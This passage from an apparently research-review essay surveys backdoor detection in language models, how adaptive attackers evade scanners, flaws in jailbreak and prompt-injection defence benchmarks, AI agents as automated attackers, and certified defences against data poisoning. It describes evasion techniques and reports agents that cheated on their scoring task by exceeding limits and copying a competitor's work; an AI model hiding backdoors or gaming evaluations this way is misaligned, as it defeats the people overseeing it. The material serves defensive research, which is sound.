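Backdoors are also "fuzzy", so the scanner can succeed with only part of the trigger phrase. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers, and that the position of the trigger in the prompt hardly mattered. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this fuzziness by training the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, but they did not test their scanner against such an attacker.

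They did test two older detectors, and both did worse than their original papers had claimed, even though the backdoor was of the simplest kind. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the hidden output, found about 92% of the poisoned versions of one Microsoft model but only 43% of those of a smaller Qwen model. ICLScan found 33% of the first group and none of the second. Since these results changed with a new laboratory and a new set of poisoned models, Microsoft's scanner may also do worse when others try it. Microsoft warns in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers inserted as a "fingerprint" to identify a model. The company recommends using it as one defence among several.

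### Triggers defined by meaning

A backdoor can be triggered by the meaning of a user's message rather than a specific phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books did not trigger the quotation. Users can express an obsession in many ways, so there may be no string for a scanner to recover.

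In September 2026 they tried the leakage step of Microsoft's scanner on a model with a trigger of this sort. Only one of 512 samples contained a hint of the trigger. In Microsoft's own experiments, the trigger had appeared on average in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the task. The scanner's second step looks for recurring text, so it can't pick out a hint that appears only once.

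However, the two experiments also differed in how often the trigger appeared. Microsoft's team put it in half of the training examples, while Haselhorst and colleagues put it in about 5%. A model probably memorises a phrase better when it sees it more often, so the lower frequency may partly explain the weak leak. Testing a fixed phrase at 5% would separate the two explanations. It would also be more realistic, since an attacker who poisons web pages cannot realistically control half of the training data.

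Their own detector needs a second model that the user trusts. They fine-tune the trusted model on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its internal activations match those of the suspect model. These prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and look for where the activations differ.

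The difference also shows up on prompts close to the trigger. The researchers sorted their test prompts into 518 groups of ten, and the group about Harry Potter was about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts met the exact condition. Someone reading the top of the ranked list would get a good idea of where to look. In all eight backdoored models tested, prompts with the actual trigger stood out clearly. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, expecting that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar. The method also helps much less with a trigger made of random characters, because such a trigger has no related topics.

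Haselhorst and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the trusted model. They conclude that hiding the backdoor ruins it, but in one setting the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place out of 518. Someone checking only the top ten would have missed it, and a 48% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try the trigger twice. They ran this test on only one backdoor.

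### Reading the trigger from the weights

Running a suspect model carries some risk if it can use tools, and in November 2026 Khilar, an independent researcher, showed that this is not always necessary. The method starts with the difference ΔW between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted model with the same origin. For each token k in the vocabulary, it takes the numbers x(k) by which the trusted model represents that token at a given layer, and measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on them:

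σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

A fine-tune that taught the model to watch for a certain word should give that word an unusually high σ. By itself this hardly works, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore computes σ for several clean fine-tuned models as well, and asks how far the suspect's value lies above theirs:

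z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for that token in the clean comparisons. The program takes each token's highest z over the early layers and reports the token with the largest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar fixed the procedure in advance and then applied it to new triggers. The procedure identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker left the first six layers unchanged and put the backdoor above them, the procedure still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases.

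The method failed completely against two better attacks. One attacker kept the backdoor out of the first 13 layers and filled them with changes of a normal size, which reduced the method's score to 0 of 16. The backdoor worked as well as before when those changes were random noise. The other attacker added the method's detection formula to the training objective as a penalty. The method then found neither of the two triggers at any penalty strength, while the backdoor still worked every time and the model's ordinary answers were as accurate as before.

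In every penalised model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, and was lost only when the program combined the results from all the places into a single answer. A version that reports about ten candidates would have caught these backdoors, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms it would raise. An attacker could also train against the new version. Attackers and defenders may keep adapting to each other indefinitely, since cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs the weights directly can hide certain backdoors from any practical inspection.

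The failures of Khilar's detector are more useful to a user than another perfect score would have been, because they show what it takes for an attacker to evade it. Nobody has published that information for Microsoft's scanner.

### What remains untested

| Scanner | Model sizes, in weights | Triggers | Attackers who know the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 270 million to 14 billion | two fixed phrases | none |
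| Haselhorst and colleagues | 7 to 9 billion | meanings, fixed phrases, strings of characters | one type of attack, on one backdoor |
| Khilar | about 350 to 500 million | fixed two-word phrases | several, two of which defeat it |

None of the three used TrojAI's sealed test models, so their results cannot be ranked against each other or against the programme's detectors. The largest model in the table has 14 billion weights, a fifth of the size of Llama 3.1 70B. The method that analyses weights is the furthest from practical use, because a user would have to apply it to models many times larger than any it has worked on, and Lelle's results suggest that weight analysis gets worse well before models reach that size.

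Several kinds of model are also missing from the tests. Microsoft's team has not tried its scanner on models that handle images as well as text. Haselhorst and colleagues also leave out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and models that reason at length before answering. Microsoft's tests did include three poisoned versions of one reasoning model, but the scanner ignored the reasoning when scoring candidates.

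The range of triggers is also narrow. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) reviews earlier work that includes a backdoor that fine-tuning activates and another whose trigger is split across a conversation. The fine-tuning trigger is especially a problem for a company that downloads a model to adapt it, because the model it scans on arrival contains no phrase to find and may misbehave only after the company's own training. The company would have to scan the model again before deploying it. Customers who can only use a model through an API can't run any of these scanners, since all three need access to its weights or internal activations.

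## Why is there no common benchmark for defences?

Developers have tested most defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection in different ways, as they did with the backdoor scanners, so nobody can rank them. A benchmark is a shared test that gives comparable scores. Researchers have a good one for a narrow problem with image classifiers, and several partial ones for language models. They lack a common one because they measure different things, and because the strongest attack on a defence depends on how that defence works, which makes any fixed list of attacks a poor test.

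### What a benchmark must fix

A benchmark for defences has to specify five things. The first is the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The second is a limit on the attacker's budget, in tries, computing time or money. The third is a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded, and the fourth is a measure of how much less useful the defence makes the system for honest users. The fifth is the exact version of the model, since a defence can look good just because the underlying model was already hard to attack.

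Suppose that two laboratories each build a defence for the insurer's chatbot, and each reports an attack success rate of 5%. The first laboratory took 200 forbidden requests, tried one published jailbreak on each, and got 10 forbidden answers. The second also used 200 requests, but it let an attacker who had studied the defence make 100 tries at each one, and counted a request as lost if any try worked. It lost 10 as well. If every try had the same chance p of working, independently of the others, the second result means that

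1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.05

so p is about 0.0005, or one try in 2,000. For the first defence it is one in 20. An attacker with 100 tries per request would break the first defence on about 99% of the requests.

The second defence turns away 30% of customers with ordinary questions, while the first turns away 1%, so the second may not be the better choice even though it looks far better at first. The first laboratory may also have tested a model that the provider has since replaced. The insurer therefore can't use the two figures of 5% to choose between the defences, although both are correct.

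Real comparisons have gone wrong because one attack got more tries than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a well-known paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one on the same model. The new attack could use the best of 392 answers to each request, while the older one got a single answer. A request that produces forbidden text only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of doing so at least once in 392 tries.

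Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft then measured how often repeated requests succeed without any jailbreak. They sent plain forbidden requests to the model Llama 2 7B up to 50 times each, with its output made more random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In a large comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best had scored 88% on the same model and most of the others below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a jailbreak is hardly an advance if it works no better than repeating the request.

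The choice of requests matters too, because a test that includes permitted requests marks a model down for answering them. The same comparison used 160 requests that were supposedly against AI companies' rules, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about politics, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

### How image classifiers got a yardstick

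The image problem avoids most of these difficulties. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argued that a defence without a threat model is not a scientific claim, since either no experiment could refute it or any experiment could. For images, the usual limit ε on the change to each pixel turns robustness into an exact quantity, the average over all test images x, with correct labels y, of

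max L(f(x′), y), over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here f is the classifier, L measures its error, and D is the size of the change from x to x′. The tester finds the permitted change that causes the largest error on each image, then averages those errors. The maximum is usually too hard to compute exactly because there are too many possible changes, so testers estimate it with the strongest attack they have. If that attack is weak, the defence looks better than it is.

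*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) standardised how adversarial robustness is estimated. It ran each classifier through AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and published the results on a leaderboard that grew to more than 120 models. An earlier large study using AutoAttack had found almost all the defences tested to be weaker than their developers had reported. Because developers may tailor defences to a fixed set of attacks, RobustBench also accepted results from outsiders who had adapted an attack to a particular defence.

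This was possible largely because the limit on pixel changes is the same for every attacker. The loss of usefulness is also easy to measure as the drop in accuracy on unaltered images. And the same few programs can attack almost any classifier, so one set of attacks was a reasonable test for all of them.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the benchmark, reporting that even simple detectors recognise nearly all of AutoAttack's images at the standard perturbation limit, and that the attack gets weaker as image resolution rises. The first objection is not very strong, because an attacker who knows about a detector can try to fool it along with the classifier, and researchers have done so. The second is more worrying, since a good score on large images may partly reflect a weaker attack.

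Carlini and colleagues accept that the pixel limit is a poor match for real threats but defend it, arguing that a classifier that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker too. A bad score on this kind of benchmark is therefore informative, but a good score does not show that a classifier is safe to use.

### Why fixed attacks mislead

Nobody has built an equivalent of AutoAttack for language models. Many researchers instead test their defences on a fixed collection of known attack prompts written to beat older models. Developers may have trained the defence on similar prompts. Even without such training, ordinary testing is a poor measure of a system's worst case, because attackers do not choose cases at random. As Carlini and colleagues point out, a system that fails once in a billion cases has less than a 0.1% chance of failing during a million random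 tests.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Three of the 12 defences change only the prompt. One, RPO, adds a prompt optimised to stop jailbreaks, and two adaptive attacks succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. The other two are mainly for prompt injection. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, and adaptive ones more than 95% of the time. The full results are less uniform, and the 1% comes from Spotlighting on a version of Llama that its developers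 had already trained to resist prompt injection. The table gives results for two other models, with the share of ordinary tasks each system completed.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | adaptive attack | tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | adaptive attack | tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 0% | 47% | 76% |
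| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| PIGuard (a detector) | 0% | 71% | 39% | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 58% | 0% | 71% | 66% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack failed every time even without a defence, so only the adaptive attack can show whether any of the four defences helps. Spotlighting reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, about as much as PIGuard did, without PIGuard's loss of usefulness. On Gemini, Spotlighting did almost nothing and PIGuard was the best of the four, but it cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The ranking of these defences therefore depends on the model. With only 80 test cases, small differences such as 75% against 69% could easily be due to chance.

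The score also depends on whether the attacker has information about how the defence works. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time without this information and 95% of the time with it.

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 people. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker tried, the automated attacker succeeded in 69% within 800 queries, and at least one person succeeded in every scenario. This comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the automated attacker had a single run. Success rates per submission were hard to interpret. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash on 24% of submissions with one detector in place and 9% without it. A detector is unlikely to help attackers, so the difference probably comes from who was trying and how hard they tried.

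The results of Nasr and colleagues do not show that every defence fails. The researchers left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can do fewer kinds of task, and a fair benchmark would have to count that against them. The researchers also warn against comparing their figures across defences, because they mostly used the test from each defence's original paper.

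Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a chatbot's instructions and tested nine configurations, one without any defence. An automated attacker made ten attempts per round and learned from the replies. After 25 rounds, none of the defences had failed completely. With more time, the attacker extracted nearly everything from each of the five defences that relied on instructions to the model or on screening its input. The first failed at round 39 and the last at round 277, so a short test would have badly overrated them.

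Only the two configurations with an output filter leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each. The filter is ordinary program code that blocks any reply containing text from the hidden instructions, so a prompt that makes the model ignore a rule does not disable the filter.

However, the program that scored the attacks also looked for exact matches. A reply that reworded or encoded a secret could get past the filter and still count as no leak, so the test was bound to favour this defence. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss such leaks. Most of the team work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

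The definition of success also affects another result from Deep and colleagues. Without the filter, the combination of all the other defences leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a highest score of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so these attacks obtained only the chatbot's name or fragments of its instructions. If success means obtaining a secret, this configuration also stopped every attack, though they report only one run of it.

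Output filtering works best when a developer can list exactly what the model must not reveal, such as passwords. No one can list every harmful answer, so tests of jailbreaks usually need a judge.

### Unreliable judges

The judge is usually another language model, because having people read every answer in a large test is too slow and expensive. Precision and recall describe how good the judge is. Precision is the share of the answers it flags that are harmful, and recall is the share of the harmful answers that it flags.

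*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier built for the task had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it flagged about 117 answers for every 100 that were harmful. Three general chat models had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.65 down to 0.06. The least sensitive of them flagged only about seven answers for every 100 that were harmful. The same attack could therefore appear to succeed often or almost never, depending on the judge.

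Using the same judge for every system does not solve the problem, because the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues put this in a formula. If a share α of attacks truly succeed, the expected reported rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags as successes, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it flags as successes. Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each system correctly. On the first system, it flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so it reports a success rate of 60%. On the second, it flags 76% of the successes and 16% of the failures, so it reports 46%. The second system therefore looks much safer even though the two are equally safe.

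*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides evidence that judges' mistakes vary in this way. It compares the verdicts of four judges with human labels collected for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. One judge's ROC-AUC on answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

These errors can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it fell to last place after each attack's rate was corrected by multiplying it by the judge's precision for that attack. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 tries per request, so it is likely to eventually produce a harmless answer that the judge mistakes for a harmful one. Adding more judges did not solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them made the same mistake.

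The comparison with a coin flip understates how well judges would do on a normal mix of answers, because people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. Flagged answers are the right ones to check for inflated success rates, but without labels for the rest, the correction cannot add back successes that the flagging judge missed.

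The human labels also depend on a choice about what counts as harmful. Labellers counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. A benchmark meant to measure real damage would need a different rule and probably experts to apply it.

An attacker can also exploit a judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that attacks can substantially inflate judges' scores, and that no defence in its tests was best for robustness, usefulness and cost at once. Because judges can be exploited, Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

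Researchers could improve this with little effort by having people label a sample of answers and publishing the judge's precision and recall, as Gao recommends. Chouldechova and colleagues would want these figures for each model and each attack separately. Readers could then see when a difference between two defences is smaller than the judge's error, though this would not make the judges accurate.

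### How a useless defence can win

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score, even from a perfect judge, unless the benchmark also includes harmless requests. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, using agents that browse the web for a user. They took a detector that had stopped almost none of their attack pages and trained it further on those pages. For agents that read both the page's code and a screenshot, the attacks' success rate fell from 87% to 0%.

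The researchers then replaced the malicious pop-ups with legitimate notices. The retrained detector raised a false alarm on 76.7% of these pages, compared with 1.1% before. For agents that see only the screenshot, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. The detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, yet it would rank first on a benchmark that reports only attack success.

Measuring a defence's usefulness requires harmless cases that resemble the attacks, as the legitimate pop-ups did, because those are the cases it has to distinguish from attacks. Easy cases are not enough, since none of the original detectors raised a false alarm on a small set of clean pages and pages with an ordinary cookie banner.

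### What the current benchmarks cover

HarmBench is one of the most widely used benchmarks for jailbreaks. Its test set has 400 harmful requests in several categories, and it includes a classifier to judge the answers. Researchers can therefore share requests and a judge, but they still choose the attacks and the budget themselves. JailbreakBench, from 2024, is smaller, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, which show whether a defence refuses too much. It also publishes the jailbreak prompts that researchers submit. Both benchmarks rely on automated judges, and a defence that does well against published prompts may still fail against new ones.

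AgentDojo tests prompt injection in a simulated workplace with tools such as email and a travel-booking service. It gives an assistant a task from the user and hides an attacker's conflicting instruction in the material the assistant reads. A program then checks whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task and whether it finished the user's. This mostly avoids the need for a judge, although Nasr and colleagues found some cases where the program was wrong and asked people to decide. AgentDojo's main weakness is that it comes only with fixed attacks, which new defences quickly beat. The adaptive results for Spotlighting and MELON came from attacks that Nasr and colleagues added to AgentDojo's tasks.

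For backdoors in language models, *BackdoorLLM* (2024) includes four types of attack and seven defences, so that researchers can compare the defences on the same models and tasks. Reese and colleagues describe it as one of the first benchmarks of its kind. *ELBA-Bench* (2025), which appeared about six months later, also presents itself as comprehensive and unified. It focuses on attacks that train only a small part of a model or none of it. A defence tested on only one of these benchmarks has no score on the other, so having two benchmarks partly recreates the problem of comparing defences.

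Another difficulty is that researchers usually test attacks and defences on models they trained themselves. For *SecurityNet*, Zhang, Li and colleagues collected 910 models that other people had published, mostly image classifiers, and repeated some standard tests on them. Attacks that copy a model and adversarial inputs both worked less well on models that were more accurate at their own task. Neural Cleanse, the early backdoor detector, raised many false alarms. An experiment on a small, mediocre model may therefore make some attacks and detectors look more effective than they are. The collection gives researchers more realistic models to test, but it does not standardise an attacker's budget.

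AdaptiveVPI, the benchmark for web agents, comes closest to specifying all five requirements. It has 360 attack pages. An adaptive attacker gets ten rounds per page and a description of the defence, but no access to the defence's weights. The benchmark records separately whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and completed the harmful action. All three measures come from web addresses, actions and server logs, so no language model has to judge them.

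Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, but much of this had little to do with adaptation, because most of the defences barely worked even on the fixed pages. Attacks using the fixed pages succeeded about 90% of the time without any defence, and three detectors flagged none of these pages. Adaptation made a large difference for only a few defences, such as SnapGuard, where the success rate rose from 16% to 81% against agents that read the page's code. All of these tests used agents built on one small model with eight billion weights, so the benchmark has not yet measured how well the same defences protect a leading commercial agent.

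Standards bodies have contributed parts of a common test. NIST ran TrojAI's sealed tests and publishes the taxonomy of attacks by Vassilev and colleagues, which gives researchers shared terms but no pass mark. MLCommons, an industry consortium, released AILuminate in December 2024 to grade the safety of chat systems, keeping some prompts secret so that developers could not train on them. In October 2025 it released a draft jailbreak benchmark that compares a system's safety with and without attacks. Both benchmarks grade whole systems, so they do not directly show how much a particular defence contributed.

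| Benchmark | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | harmful requests, a judge | attacks, budget, loss of usefulness |
| JailbreakBench | harmful and harmless requests, a judge | attacks designed for a new defence |
| AgentDojo | tasks, tools, automatic checks of success and usefulness | adaptive attacks and their budget |
| BackdoorLLM | types of backdoor, a set of defences | attackers who adapt to a defence |
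| SecurityNet | a collection of public models | the attacker's budget |
| AdaptiveVPI | pages, knowledge, budget, three levels of success | larger models, attacks other than pop-ups |

### Could an AI agent be the standard attacker?

A benchmark could standardise the attacker instead of the attacks. Every defence would face the same AI agent, with the same instructions and computing budget, and the agent would look for the best attack on each one. Any laboratory could repeat this adaptive test without hiring experts.

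*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents were good enough to break defences. It gave them the code of 75 defences for image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 from a set of simplified exercises. A defence counted as broken if the agent reduced the classifier's accuracy by more than half. The best agent on the real code broke 11 of the 51, or about 21%. A different model broke 18 of the 24 exercises, or 75%, but did worse on the real code.

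These were models from early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the reasons for the failures still matter for designing a benchmark. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that did not exist in it. A benchmark that counts every such failure as robustness would reward researchers for writing code that is hard to run.

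By 2026, agents were improving on human-designed attacks. The agents in *Claudini* (2026) had access to more than 30 existing attack methods and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. They wrote and tested their own methods, mostly by combining and tuning the existing ones. Against an OpenAI safety filter, the best new method succeeded on 80% of requests not used to develop it, compared with less than 50% for the best existing method. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, the figures were 100% and 82%.

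One proposal is that every new defence should have to survive an automated search of this kind before anyone believes it is robust. This is a sensible minimum requirement, because a defence that fails is clearly weak and its developers can find out before publication. But these particular attacks need access to the model's weights, and they try to make the model produce an exact piece of text. They cannot directly test a closed commercial product, and they are less suited to goals that are hard to define, such as getting useful help with a crime.

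The agents also cheated. In one run, an agent that had run out of real improvements exceeded the length limit for attack text and searched for lucky random starting points. This greatly improved its score on the practice target, but its attacks worked no better on unseen targets. Another agent began building on a competitor's solutions after looking at them on the computers they shared. A standard attacker would therefore need hidden targets, isolated machines and people to check its work.

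The main objection is that the benchmark would become outdated as agents change. On the same task, where a lower score means a stronger attack, the best methods from Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.24 and 0.26 on unseen targets. GPT-5.5's best legitimate method scored 2.10, and GLM-5.1's scored 3.64. The library of earlier attacks also affected the scores. Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 on its practice targets with the full library, but only 2.12 when it started with a single method. Defences tested with different agents in spring and autumn would not have comparable scores, even if the rest of the test stayed the same.

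Ageing is partly useful because real attackers get better tools too. If a defence's score falls when the agent improves, users learn something about how well it protects them now. But ageing also makes it hard to compare defences tested at different times. The organisers could solve this by publishing the exact agent, library and budget, and by retesting all the old defences whenever any of these changed.

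A common benchmark would take a lot of work, because someone would have to maintain the old defences as well as the attacker, and research code quickly stops running. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found 211 suitable papers with public code when they built AutoAdvExBench, but could get the defences from only 46 of them to run, after spending up to a few hours on each. Outsiders could not repeat a test of a commercial product once the company had withdrawn the old version of its model.

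## What can be proved about poisoned training data?

Researchers can prove that an attacker who changes up to a stated number of training examples cannot alter a particular answer from the model. These proofs work for small classifiers and, since 2026, for language models that a company fine-tunes on its own data. They do not yet work for pre-training at any useful scale, although pre-training data is the easiest for an outsider to poison.

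Reese and colleagues describe most methods of removing backdoors as ad hoc, and say that attackers who adapt can easily break them. A certificate for training data would end this contest between attackers and defenders as long as the attacker adds, deletes or rewrites no more than a set number of examples, whatever those examples contain.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced the method that most later work builds on. The developer splits the training examples into separate parts and trains one model on each part. All the models vote on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins. Since each example belongs to only one part, adding or deleting an example affects only one model and so changes at most one vote.

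Suppose the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂. The worst that one changed example can do is move a vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. After k changes, the lead is still at least V₁ − V₂ − 2k. The winner therefore survives any k changes if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

because at least one vote of the lead remains. All other answers start further behind than the runner-up, so they cannot win either.

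For example, suppose 101 models vote on the next word of a sentence, and three words get 71, 24 and 6 votes. The lead is 47, which equals 2 × 23 + 1, so 23 changes cannot alter the winner. In the worst case, 23 changes would leave it ahead by 48 votes to 47, and a 24th would make it lose by 47 to 48.

The proof requires that adding one example leaves all the other parts unchanged. Levine and Feizi therefore calculate each example's part from its own content. If they assigned examples to parts in turn, one extra example at the front would push all the later ones into different parts. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that the same examples always produce the same model. An attacker who rewrites an example may move it to a different part and affect two models, so a rewrite counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion.

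The certificate applies even if the training data is already poisoned. If the data contains k planted examples and the lead is at least 2k + 1, models trained without those examples would have chosen the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. This works because the models vote on the input they receive, including any trigger.

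### The price in accuracy

The lead cannot exceed the number of models, so a larger certificate requires more models, each of which then learns from fewer examples. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The last column gives the largest number of training examples that an attacker can insert or delete while at least half of the test images are provably still classified correctly.

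| Data | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23% | 45% | none |

Digits are easy enough to classify that voting makes up for very weak models. When the training data is split into 3,000 parts, each model is trained on about 20 images and is right only half the time, yet the vote is right 93% of the time. Photographs are harder to classify, and increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 lowers the accuracy and weakens the certificate. With 1,000 models, the vote is wrong on more than half of the images even without an attack.

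The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models reached 89% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test images provably stayed the same when up to 392 training labels were changed. All the models could share an image encoder trained on all the unlabelled photographs, so each needed only a few labels. The proof assumes those photographs are clean. Fine-tuning has the same structure, since a large shared model that everyone trusts is trained further on a small amount of data that may be poisoned.

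*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates from partition-and-vote by reusing each example in several models according to a fixed pattern. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition-and-vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. This would limit further gains to that factor, which could still matter a great deal in practice.

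### Why text breaks the simple proof

A classifier picks one answer from a short list, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write 50,000¹⁰⁰ different texts of 100 tokens. Separately trained models will rarely write exactly the same text, so if they vote on complete answers, no answer has a useful lead.

Voting on one token at a time keeps the votes from splitting across many different outputs, but the certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the second token, every model receives different text from then on, including the models trained on unpoisoned data. A few poisoned examples can then indirectly change every model's vote on later tokens.

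*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) solves this by certifying the tokens in sequence. All the models vote on the first token, the system adds the winner to every model's input, and they vote again. If the attacker can make too few changes to alter the first vote, the untouched models all receive the same input for the second vote, so the simple proof applies again. The certificate for a passage is the smallest of the certificates for its tokens.

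Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token changes. It is often stricter than a user needs. If poisoning makes a model begin its cleaning advice with "To" instead of "You", the change is harmless, but the user does need to know that the model will not advise mixing bleach with ammonia. They call this validity, meaning that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful output.

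### Certifying against a chosen output

Targeted Partition Aggregation, their new algorithm, calculates how many votes an attacker must move to make a chosen token win. The cheapest attack always takes votes from whichever rival is ahead at that point and gives them to the target. In the example with 101 models, an attacker who wants the 6-vote word to win needs 33 changes, which turn 71 against 6 into 38 against 39. With 32 changes, the word still loses by 38 to 39. (The formula printed in the paper returns the target's final total, 39, so one has to subtract the 6 votes it started with.)

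When the top answers are close, breaking one property can take far more changed votes than breaking the other. If the votes are 50, 45 and 5, with one vote for something else, three changes can replace the winner with the runner-up. Making the 5-vote word win takes 29 changes, because the attacker has to bring both leaders down to 33 votes each. A developer who considered only stability would think this answer almost unprotected, even if the 5-vote word were the only dangerous one.

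To certify against a harmful phrase, the system gives the models the beginning of the phrase and calculates how much poisoning it would take to make the phrase's next token win the vote. It repeats this for every token and keeps the smallest number. That number is a cautious estimate, because an attacker who wants the whole phrase has to win every vote. But the certificate covers only that exact phrase, and a reworded version needs its own. The method therefore suits an assistant that chooses from a fixed list of tools better than one that gives open-ended advice.

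Ghitu and Wicker tested it on that task. They split 50,000 example requests, each calling for one of 150 tools, into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned an adapter for a language model with one billion weights on each part. In the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system issue a different valid tool call. The theoretical maximum for 500 models is about 250, so the models must have been almost unanimous.

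However, the models were often unanimously wrong. The system chose the correct tool only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. It also took 150 seconds per answer on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, because it ran the 500 models one after another. Running them in parallel on enough processors could remove most of that delay, but would cost much more. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

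The guarantees for ordinary text are much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained three models with one to four billion weights to give helpful and harmless replies, using a set of human preferences between pairs of answers that they split into 20 parts. Twenty models can withstand at most nine changes under plain voting, since 2 × 9 + 1 = 19. The table gives the average number of tokens certified at the start of an answer. In a run-off, the models vote again between the two leading tokens.

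| Guarantee | One changed example | Nine changed examples |
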